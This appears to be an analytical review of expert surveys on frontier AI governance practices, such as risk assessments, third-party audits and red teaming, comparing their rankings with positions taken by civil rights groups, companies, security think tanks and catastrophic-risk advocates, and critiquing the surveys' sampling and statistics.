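# Expert rankings of frontier AI governance measures compared with measures that other groups also back

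## The measures, the groups and the kinds of survey

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, company practices and institutions meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023, several teams of researchers have asked experts which measures AI developers should adopt and which would do most to prevent a catastrophe. Civil rights organisations, technology companies and national security think tanks have also published proposals. These include some of the measures the experts favoured, often for different reasons and in a different form. This overlap matters in practice. Arnold and Toner (2024) argue in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington, where dozens of AI bills had largely stalled when they wrote.

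"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as one reason to start regulation with frontier AI, since a government can follow a handful of firms without a large increase in capacity. Extreme risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. The term excludes serious but smaller harms, such as those a biased hiring tool can cause.

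A governance measure is a rule, practice or structure meant to make an AI developer act more safely, whether or not the law requires it. One example is a safety framework, in which a developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does to keep them from causing harm. Most leading developers published one before any US state required it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, then required publication and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A second California law, SB 813, sets up a class of government-credentialed outside auditors, but no developer has to hire one.

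### The four groups

Much of the evidence about which groups want which measures comes from one public consultation. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include, and received 10,068 comments. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the rest.

Ethics and rights groups worry mainly about discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the White House that AI had led to wrongful arrests, refused loans and poorer health care for marginalised communities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, focused on police and government use of AI.

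AI companies worry that rules will slow them down, or that fifty states will each write different ones. The Frontier Model Forum represents the largest developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and TechNet represents a wider set of technology firms. Treating the industry as one group hides disagreements among companies. Carvão and his co-authors found little advocacy for safety in industry comments, with Anthropic a notable exception.

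The security community worries mainly about rival states, stolen models, and AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks. It includes the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Just Security, CNAS used its comment on the Action Plan to press the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China.

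The catastrophic-risk community fears that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised the community's best-known text, a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran the first of the expert surveys, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

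People and organisations can belong to several of these groups. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that company executives signed the extinction statement along with leading scientists. They also discuss Anthropic, an AI company, as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk. The surveyed experts overlap with industry too. Schuett and colleagues counted 25 people from AGI labs (their name for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) among 51 respondents, so some of the agreement between experts and industry may be agreement among people in the industry.

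Researchers on AI ethics and researchers on AI safety are far apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each dealt with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also calls the split "a structural reality". Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about poor transparency, research that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. Papers are a poor guide to lobbying positions, though. Arnold and Toner name several policy measures they think both camps could support for their own reasons, including third-party audits, public tracking of AI incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability.

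### How far a group backs a measure

A consensus measure is one that ethics, industry and security groups and those worried about extreme risk each back in some form. The groups can back it for different reasons. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a rule without resolving their deeper dispute.

Groups can back a measure "in some form" in very different ways, so it helps to separate four levels of backing. The Action Plan comments differed widely on impact assessments, which are studies of how an AI system may affect people.

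| Level of backing | Example: impact assessments |
|---|---|
| Supports it as a legal duty | The Leadership Conference asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments |
| Supports it as a voluntary practice | IBM encouraged voluntary assessments of high-risk systems in place of mandatory third-party audits |
| No position found | An organisation whose published statements leave the subject out |
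| Opposes it | True Ventures, an investment firm, called them a "gut punch to startups" |

IBM's answer shows why the second level needs care. A company can favour the voluntary version of a measure partly because it hopes to avoid the compulsory one, and a legislator who counted IBM as a supporter of the compulsory version would be wrong. Companies also differ from one another. Anthropic told the same White House office that, given evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them, so "industry" has no single place on the scale.

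A group's silence on a measure is not evidence that it supports the measure. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) analysed 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations and found that frontier developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, while advocacy organisations concentrated on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. A developer that left out evidence of risks may oppose new testing rules, or may have preferred to devote its submission to power supply when the government had asked how to promote American leadership. Taking part in a process is not evidence of support either. The reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the large developers, which together cover all four groups, but reviewers comment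 on a text without endorsing a policy.

Signing a voluntary pledge shows some support for a measure, but less than backing a bill does, because a company can easily drop a pledge, while a law may let the state punish it later. *The Elite Eight* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) notes that some AI companies failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised. Support for a bill also has to be read against the version the company backed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, so a company that welcomed the final act did not necessarily accept the provisions that lawmakers had removed.

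### Five questions for a panel

Whether a measure comes out near the top of an expert survey depends heavily on what the researchers asked. There are at least five different questions:

1. Should developers do this?
2. Would it work, in the sense of achieving its immediate aim?
3. Is it feasible, technically and politically?
4. By how much would it lower the risk?
5. Where should the next unit of effort go, whether that is a researcher's month or a million dollars?

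One hypothetical measure is a yearly shutdown drill, in which every frontier developer practises switching off a deployed model in all its data centres. Hardly anyone would object, so it would do very well on question 1. It would probably work, since people who rehearse a procedure carry it out faster, and it might take a company a few days.

Now put some made-up numbers on the risk. With no drills at all, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 2%. Suppose also that a quick shutdown could stop one in twenty of those catastrophes, and that companies with drills would manage it half the time while companies without them never would. If every developer holds drills, the reduction is

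2% × 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.05 percentage points,

which takes the risk from 2% to 1.95%. If nine developers out of ten hold drills already, and each accounts for an equal share of the risk, persuading the tenth gains only 0.005 points. The drill could therefore come first in a survey of what companies should do, well down a list of measures by risk removed, and close to last on where to spend the next million dollars. None of the experts would have contradicted themselves.

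In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European experts on the future of AI governance. Most of the experts considered new ways for citizens to take part highly desirable, but citizen participation came last when they ranked a list of priorities. The researchers suspect that doubts about feasibility affected the ranking. Several respondents also complained that they valued many of the options equally and found them hard to rank, and the second round had no ranking questions.

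Schuett and colleagues asked what AGI labs *should* do, which is question 1. Later surveys covered some of the other questions, so if a measure ranks high in one survey and in the middle of another, the gap may reflect the different questions more than a shift in opinion.

### Scales, samples and rounds

On an agreement scale, respondents read a statement and choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues scored the answers from -2 to 2 and reported the mean agreement (M). An M close to 2 means that almost everyone agreed strongly. An M of 0 is ambiguous, because it can come from a panel with no opinion or from one split evenly between agreement and disagreement. Scores can also bunch near the top of the scale, as they did in this survey, where the average across all 50 statements was 1.39. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised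 agreement, since the statements did not specify how a lab would carry out each practice. The survey also did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Most of these panels are purposive samples, in which researchers pick respondents for their knowledge rather than at random. This makes sense in a small field, where a random draw would include many people who know little about the subject. However, nobody can calculate how closely such a panel matches expert opinion as a whole, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list was probably biased towards experts they already knew. A panel's makeup can also affect its findings. Ojanen and colleagues had two industry respondents in their first round and one in their second. Their panel ranked regulation's danger to innovation last among the key issues, and the researchers say this may reflect who was on the panel.

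A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, usually see how the rest of the panel answered, and may then revise their own answers. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that anonymity helps keep authority and reputation from dominating. Opinions often converge over the rounds, whether because people heard a good argument or because they did not want to stand alone, and the final figures look the same in both cases. Ojanen and colleagues used a variant, the Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out disagreements. They let new experts join halfway and shared only the general findings of the first round.

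### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly compared expert rankings of frontier AI measures with the positions of the other groups. The closest is a list by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk. The list covers eight of the group's own proposals, including national security audits and mandatory reports of cyber breaches, and pairs most of them with supportive quotations from companies, trade associations and think tanks. It is not based on an expert survey and quotes no civil rights organisation. The group says its examples are not exhaustive, and because it was looking for support for its own proposals, it had little reason to look for opposition.

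Researchers have made comparisons that resemble the missing one. Hung and colleagues compared the judgements of 272 experts with 684 US federal documents on AI and found, for instance, that finance and health care received less attention than the experts' view of their vulnerability would suggest. But those experts, in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had rated how exposed each sector is and had not ranked measures for frontier developers. Carvão and colleagues score policy texts on five aims, including civil rights and national security, but the scores describe what a policy emphasises, not who supports it. Tran and Gueorguieva (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, sort commenters by type across 2,664 comments on 40 potential US regulations, but they study the evidence each type supplies. They found that comments from businesses contained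 less evidence than others of the same length.

Anyone making the comparison therefore has to combine survey results with public comments, laws and pledges, which rarely describe a measure in the same words as the surveys. In 2023 the experts gave very strong support to the general idea that AGI labs should commission third-party audits of their models, while IBM objected in 2025 to mandatory audits. An expert who strongly agreed with voluntary audits in mind would not be disagreeing with IBM, and the survey data do not show how many experts interpreted the statement that way.

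## The 2023 survey of practices at AGI labs

Schuett and colleagues ran the survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023, starting about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act. During the survey, US Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies to the White House to discuss the risks of AI.

The survey recorded expert opinion in spring 2023, when some of the practices it covered barely existed. OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour, and had announced plans for third-party audits. Schuett and colleagues found no similar audit plans at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and no public sign that any AGI lab had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. Outside groups now check some of this work. The Future of Life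 Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on risk assessment, and its company questionnaire includes six questions on external safety testing before release. Experts answering the survey today might agree just as strongly, but would probably have more specific practices in mind.

### How the survey worked

To decide whom to invite, the researchers picked sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society and a mixed category that included government and consulting firms), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation. Finally, they added experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise partly by publications and partly by role. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 responded (55.4%).

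The 50 statements came from individual labs' existing practices, labs' stated plans, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Nearly all took the form "AGI labs should do X". The practices ranged from testing models and securing them against spies to avoiding hype when announcing them. Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20, each of which 36 to 39 people answered. They could also choose "I don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers from the mean agreement (M).

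The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. The answers are therefore mostly first reactions to general ideas.

### What the experts agreed on

A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28. For the average statement, 85.2% somewhat or strongly agreed and 4.6% disagreed. These five statements had the highest means. The 95% intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Schuett and colleagues published.

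| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | The remaining answer | M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | neutral | 1.90 | 1.80 to 2.00 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | "I don't know" | 1.88 | 1.78 to 1.98 |
| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | somewhat disagree | 1.80 | 1.66 to 1.94 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 42 | 8 | neutral | 1.80 | 1.68 to 1.92 |
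| External red teaming | 42 | 8 | strongly disagree | 1.76 | 1.58 to 1.94 |

In red teaming, people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause mass harm.

Each of the five practices had the agreement of 50 of the 51 respondents (98%), as did two others: monitoring deployed systems and their uses, and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it. Ranking by percentage and ranking by mean can give quite different results. The review of research ties for first on percentage but comes twelfth on the mean, because 12 of its 50 supporters agreed only somewhat. Nobody disagreed with know-your-customer checks, which verify who a user is before giving access, but they came thirtieth on the mean because only 17 of the 38 people who answered agreed strongly.

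Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model (M = 0.4), avoiding capability jumps (0.6) and inter-lab scrutiny (0.7) had the lowest mean scores, though all three were positive. Avoiding capability jumps means not deploying a model much more capable than any existing one, and inter-lab scrutiny means letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before its release. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support. Of the 38 people who answered, 16 agreed with it, 17 were neutral or did not know, and only 5 disagreed.

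Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have doubted that labs could notify each other in practice. A workshop they held on 5 May with 21 of the people they had invited offers some support for this. Participants listed obstacles to best practices in general, including competition between labs and the worry that cooperation would break antitrust law. That worry clearly applies to companies telling each other about upcoming products.

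Respondents were divided on some other practices with middling scores. Of 51 respondents, 29 strongly agreed and 7 disagreed that labs should refrain from open-sourcing powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe, which gives a mean score of 1.25. Avoiding hype has a similar mean, 1.18, but only one person disagreed with it. A quarter of respondents did not know what to say about "enterprise risk management", and the researchers concede that they should have explained the term better.

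### Near-ties at the top

The survey separates the top of the list from the bottom fairly well. It says very little about the order *within* the top.

Suppose 51 people rate two practices. For practice A, 46 strongly agree and 5 somewhat agree. For practice B, 41 strongly agree and 10 somewhat agree. The means are

A: (46 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 51 = 1.90

B: (41 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 51 = 1.80.

Pre-deployment risk assessment has a mean score of 1.90, and third-party model audits have a mean of 1.80. The whole gap comes from five people choosing the second-strongest answer instead of the strongest. The standard errors are about 0.04 and 0.06, respectively, so the 95% intervals, 1.82 to 1.98 and 1.69 to 1.91, overlap.

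Two scores can really differ even when their intervals overlap, particularly when the same people gave both. But a more direct test also fails to separate A from B. In the clearest possible case for a real difference, five people rated B lower than A and nobody rated it higher. If those five had no real preference and each was equally likely to lean either way, all five would still lean the same way one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

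Each practice had one respondent who did not agree, so the real answers were slightly more spread out than the invented ones, and the intervals in the table are a little wider. The interval for pre-deployment risk assessment overlaps with those of the next fifteen practices, down to pausing training when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (M = 1.61). It is far from the interval for notifying other labs, which runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The intervals assume a random sample, but the sample was not random, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

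The survey therefore suggests that these experts supported risk assessment before release much more firmly than advance notice to competitors. The differences in support for risk assessments, audits and red teaming depend on only a handful of answers, too few to show that the experts preferred one to another.

### Labs, academia and civil society

Schuett and colleagues report that people at AGI labs agreed more with the statements overall (M = 1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). They describe the difference between labs and each of the other groups as statistically significant, and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. They found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

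The lack of significant differences on single statements is weak evidence that the sectors agree. The groups had 25, 13 and 13 members. On a fairly contested statement, answers have a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error of the gap between 25 lab employees and 13 academics is

√(1/25 + 1/13) ≈ 0.34.

A true gap would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or nearly a full point on a scale from -2 to 2, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level. The researchers also corrected for running many tests, because with 50 tests a few will look significant by luck. This correction raises the required gap to about 1.4 points. The groups were even smaller for optional statements. Lab staff averaged 1.22 on inter-lab scrutiny and civil society 0.17, but even this gap was not significant. Only 12 people known to work outside the labs had rated that statement. Schuett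 and colleagues warn that tests on such small groups may lack sensitivity.

The overall difference is less secure than it looks, partly because of the test used. A Mann–Whitney U test compares each member of one group with each member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. Comparing 25 people with 13 gives 325 pairs, but the researchers report a U of 325,295 for labs against academia, so they must have treated each rating as a separate observation. This exaggerates how certain the result is, because one person's 50 ratings are not independent. Somebody who agrees readily with one statement will tend to agree with the next. For labs against civil society, the researchers report a U of 1,106,715. There may be an error in the calculation, since 25 and 13 people could produce at most 812,500 pairs, even if they all rated all 50 statements.

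The other reason for doubt is that the sector means do not match the paper's appendix, which lists each group's average on every statement. Averaging those figures gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. Academics move from last place to first, and the gaps nearly disappear. The appendix counts 11 academics and 11 people from civil society where the main text has 13 of each, but it counts the same 25 lab employees, so headcounts cannot explain why the labs' figure differs. The optional statements cannot explain it either, because lab staff averaged about 1.42 on the compulsory statements and 1.43 on the optional ones. It is unclear which figures are right, and outsiders cannot easily check because the researchers withheld the data on respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity. Until someone resolves this, the claim that lab employees were the keenest group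 should carry little weight.

The gaps on particular statements offer only hints about what industry supports. Lab staff were less supportive than other respondents of notifying a state actor before deployment (0.55 against 1.23), pausing training when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36 against 1.91) and registering large training runs with a government (0.87 against 1.32). They were more supportive of giving independent researchers access to deployed models (1.38 against 0.90). This may mean that lab employees accept scrutiny more easily from researchers than from governments, but with fifty statements to choose from, it is easy to find a pattern like this by chance.

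### Who counted as civil society

Schuett and colleagues describe their respondents as leading experts from "AGI labs, academia, and civil society", but the survey offers almost no evidence that civil rights or consumer organisations had joined the consensus.

In the survey, "civil society" meant think tanks and non-profit organisations. *New Survey*, a June 2023 blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues that summarised the paper, listed the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Twelve worked at AGI labs, 11 of them at Google DeepMind. Nine had ties to think tanks or non-profits: three to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, two to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and one each to RAND, the Brookings Institution, the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. Most of the rest were at universities. Nobody on the list gave a civil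 rights, digital rights, consumer or labour organisation as their affiliation.

Another 18 respondents stayed anonymous, and some of them could have come from such groups. But if 25 respondents worked at labs and only 12 of those appear on the list, about 13 of the anonymous respondents were also lab employees, which leaves around five people from everywhere else.

Some respondents had a background in the social effects of AI. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, was the lead author of a 2019 paper on release strategies and the social impacts of language models. But a researcher with these interests is not a rights organisation, and the respondents did not speak for their employers.

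None of the survey's 50 statements mentions discrimination, privacy, labour conditions or the environment. The closest says that before deploying a powerful model, labs should notify the people it will harm. Civil society respondents rated this statement 1.33 on average, compared with 0.80 for respondents from both labs and academia, but few people answered it and the difference was not statistically significant.

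When the researchers asked what was missing, respondents suggested 50 more practices. Several were measures a rights group might propose, such as disclosing the labour practices behind training data, disclosing environmental costs, setting up ways for affected communities to give feedback, and improving staff diversity. Another suggestion was to protect whistleblowers, a subject on which the Future of Life Institute now asks companies 16 questions. Almost all the suggestions came from one person each, so they show that some respondents had these concerns but not how many. The researchers never asked the panel to rate these measures, so their absence from the 2023 ranking does not show that experts considered them unimportant.

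### The Unjournal's evaluations

In May 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two anonymous evaluations of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, say that both reviewers rated it highly and thought it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, quote the reviewers' criticisms of the sample, the choice of statements and the conclusions.

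One reviewer worried that the sample over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms, and pointed out that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The share is nearer half (25 of 51). The paper's figure of 43.9% is a share of all the sectors that respondents ticked, and some ticked more than one. Schuett and colleagues had acknowledged much of the reviewer's concern in 2023. They wrote that they had mainly sought people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and that those who replied may have differed from those who did not. They recommended that later surveys include safety engineers, scholars of science and technology, and experts from aviation and nuclear power.

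The worry about safety-minded respondents seems right to me only if one reads the survey as a poll of AI experts in general.

The makeup of the panel matters a good deal if the survey is read as a measure of expert opinion in general. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic AI risks. A panel with more sceptics would probably have given lower scores. The survey better represents specialists in AGI safety and governance, because the field was small in 2023 and the 92 people invited made up a large part of it.

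The other reviewer objected that lab employees unsurprisingly agreed with some statements because these described what labs already did or planned to do. The reviewer wanted an explicit rule for including or excluding statements. The published scores partly support the objection. At least one lab already carried out or had announced four of the top five practices: risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, audits and red teaming. Familiarity may have raised their scores, but loyalty to an employer does not explain them, because people outside the labs rated these four about as highly as lab staff did. Audits, for example, scored 1.82 outside the labs and 1.80 inside.

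Both reviewers also questioned what agreement meant. One asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. Schuett and colleagues had already called the high agreement on broad statements "a feature, not a bug", since others could work out the details of widely supported practices. They also acknowledged not saying when labs should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of a time much closer to AGI.

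The criticism of the conclusions is harder to answer. The paper states that the findings "suggest that AGI labs need to improve their risk management practices", and a reviewer could not see how this followed from the results. The survey asked what labs should do, so it provides no information about what they are doing. The researchers' evidence about current practices came from their own search of public documents, which found no chief risk officers or board risk committees. Those structures also scored only about 1.4, close to the average for the whole list, so the survey gives no reason to single them out.

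Schuett and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the evaluations. In August 2025, Reinstein called for a similar survey with more careful sample selection and question design.

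## Surveys that ask what is desirable and feasible

Experts can support a policy but doubt that it will happen. The 2023 survey could not measure this because it covered only what AGI labs should do. Two later panels, one American and one European, also judged whether policies were feasible or likely. Third-party audits were among the five most popular practices in 2023, but the American panel put mandatory audits among its least promising options.

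### RAND's Delphi study

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar ran a Delphi study for RAND, a non-profit research institution, in January and February 2025 (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). Over three online rounds, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The aim was to find measures that would give people an incentive to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, including cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make bioweapons, and loss of human control.

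The experts considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors.

Incentives to disclose flaws include bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, and legal safe harbors, which protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith. For example, a biologist who tests whether a chatbot will give useful help with making a pathogen may break the company's terms of use and risk a closed account or a lawsuit. A safe harbor removes that risk. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that small corporate safety teams cannot evaluate the full range of risks from general-purpose systems and that even small rewards would help.

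However, FAS wants Congress to create the bounties, while Romanosky and colleagues recommend concentrating on promising measures that do not need the federal government. A company can set up its own bounty quickly, but a national scheme needs legislation, so feasibility depends on a measure's design as well as its category. A bounty also pays only for finding a flaw, and the company still decides whether to delay a product to fix it.

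An unsigned summary of the RAND report, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), adds that the experts expected the measures to work best on AI developers (an average of 3.3), less well on users without bad intentions (3.0) and least well on malicious users (2.3). That order is plausible, since malicious users have little reason to follow safety standards. But the summary may be unreliable, because it gives the number of experts as 16, while RAND gives 24, and says they rated nearly all the categories as desirable, while RAND describes most as uncertain.

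By the end of the study, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. This could mean that they persuaded one another, but there are other possible reasons. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the same weeks and revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day, so the experts may have been reacting to the news. People may also have dropped out. If 24 experts began the study and only 16 finished it, which would reconcile the two figures, the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that eight experts rated a measure's feasibility at 4 out of 5 and the other sixteen averaged 2.5. The first-round mean would be

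(8 × 4 + 16 × 2.5) / 24 = 3.0,

and if the eight optimists then left, it would drop to 2.5.

The experts also thought that the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks in the next five to ten years. So far they have been right about federal legislation. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* in September 2026 that the US would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. But the government has also set up a framework for access to new models before release, and Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* in December 2026 that companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Less than two years of the forecast period have passed, though, and states have adopted their own safety laws.

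### Desirable and probable policies in Europe

Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to take part in their Policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024. Only 29 (14%) took part in at least one of its two rounds, compared with 55% of those invited to the 2023 survey. In the first round, respondents read eight statements about the future and rated each from 1 to 5, once for how desirable it was and once for how probable. On average, they considered six of the eight developments desirable:

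| Development | Desirability | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
| New ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
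| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 | 0.60 |

The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The respondents did not want either of the outcomes in the two remaining statements. They thought it likely (4.18) and very undesirable (1.67) that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. They thought it less likely (2.64) that EU regulation would drive companies and investors abroad.

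The ratings support a weaker claim than Ojanen and colleagues' conclusion that experts see the most desirable policies as some of the least feasible. Of the six developments, severe restrictions on models were rated both least probable and least desirable. The probability ratings all lie close to the middle of the scale, between 2.68 and 3.23, so the gap between desirability and probability depends mostly on how much respondents wanted each development. Some respondents may have given middling answers because they had no idea what would happen. Probability also differs from feasibility, because a government may be able to set up citizen panels and choose not to.

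Citizen participation's last place, which Ojanen and colleagues suspect reflects doubts about feasibility, is weaker evidence still. Twenty-one respondents ranked five priorities, and the sums of their ranks, where lower means higher priority, were almost level: 59 for transparency and fairness, 63 each for safety and computing power, 64 for reducing the concentration of power and 66 for citizen participation. If everyone had ranked the five at random, each would have totalled about 63, and a spread at least this wide would have appeared about 97% of the time. The ranking therefore gives no sign that the panel as a whole preferred any of the five to the others, so citizen participation's last place needs no explanation.

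The panel had much clearer views on self-regulation. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One respondent thought competition made self-regulation "wholly unsuitable" and cited the UK, where developers had not given early access for testing despite promising to. When asked what would keep EU regulation up to date, respondents rated enough resources for the authorities that enforce it as most important (4.44 out of 5). Working with industry on standards scored 3.56.

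Only three of the 29 respondents came from industry, which could have greatly affected the result on self-regulation. About half the respondents to the 2023 survey worked at AGI labs. If industry had also made up half of the European panel, and every industry member had favoured self-regulation, the share against it would have been about 40% instead of 80%. That assumption is extreme, but three respondents are too few to tell how a larger industry group would have answered.

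Ojanen and colleagues also conclude that the panel preferred enforceable rules but thought softer, voluntary measures were more probable. None of the eight statements covered how probable voluntary measures were, so this conclusion rests on the researchers' wider reading of the answers. If they are right, the European and American panels may disagree less than their results suggest. An expert who wants binding rules but expects voluntary ones could answer differently depending on whether a question is about preference or likelihood.

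### Why audits fell down the list

The surveys asked about audits in quite different ways. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which came between the 2023 survey and the RAND study, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would work against four types of systemic risk, including discrimination and harm to democracy. "Systemic risks" is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and it covers more than extreme risk.

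| Survey | What the experts judged | Result for audits |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Whether AGI labs should commission third-party audits | M = 1.80, among the top five of 50 practices |
| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Whether third-party audits would reduce systemic risks | 62% to 87% agreed, depending on the risk |
| Romanosky and colleagues | How promising mandatory audits are as a policy | Among the least promising of 11 categories |

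One possible explanation is the word "mandatory", which the 2023 statement did not contain. The RAND results are a fairly good test of whether compulsion matters, because the panel considered safety standards in both forms. Voluntary standards came out near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom. The same experts judged both in the same study, so neither the date nor the choice of panel can explain the difference. Something about compulsion lowered their opinion of standards, and it probably lowered their opinion of audits too.

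Compulsion could count against a measure in two ways, however. The experts may have thought mandatory audits a bad idea, perhaps because regulators would lack the staff to supervise them or because companies would treat them as paperwork. Or they may have liked the idea and doubted that Congress would ever pass it. With some made-up numbers, suppose that mandatory audits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10% if adopted, and voluntary standards by only 2%. If the audits have a 5% chance of adoption and the standards have a 60% chance, the expected reductions are

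mandatory audits: 10% × 5% = 0.5%

voluntary standards: 2% × 60% = 1.2%.

An expert with these beliefs would call the standards more promising despite thinking the audits five times as effective. The order would reverse if the audits' chance of adoption rose above 12%, so an election could change the ranking without any new evidence about audits.

Politics seems to be part of the explanation. The RAND experts doubted that comprehensive federal action would come and lost confidence in feasibility as the study went on. The 2024 survey measured technical feasibility, which leaves politics out, and at least 91% of its experts called every measure feasible in that sense. But politics is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, the RAND panel should have rated most measures as clearly desirable but unlikely to pass. RAND's own account lists most categories as uncertain on desirability as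 well. ThinkTankWeekly's summary describes almost exactly the result expected from politics alone, but RAND's account deserves more weight because it comes from the people who ran the study.

The earlier surveys may also have led experts to imagine audits at their best. Experts will rate audits highly if they picture a skilled auditor with full access to a model, but not if they picture one whom the company chose and who sees only what the company wants to show. The 2023 statements left such details open. The RAND experts had more reason to consider how a policy would work in practice, but "feasible" can refer either to passing a law or to making it work, so low feasibility ratings could reflect either concern.

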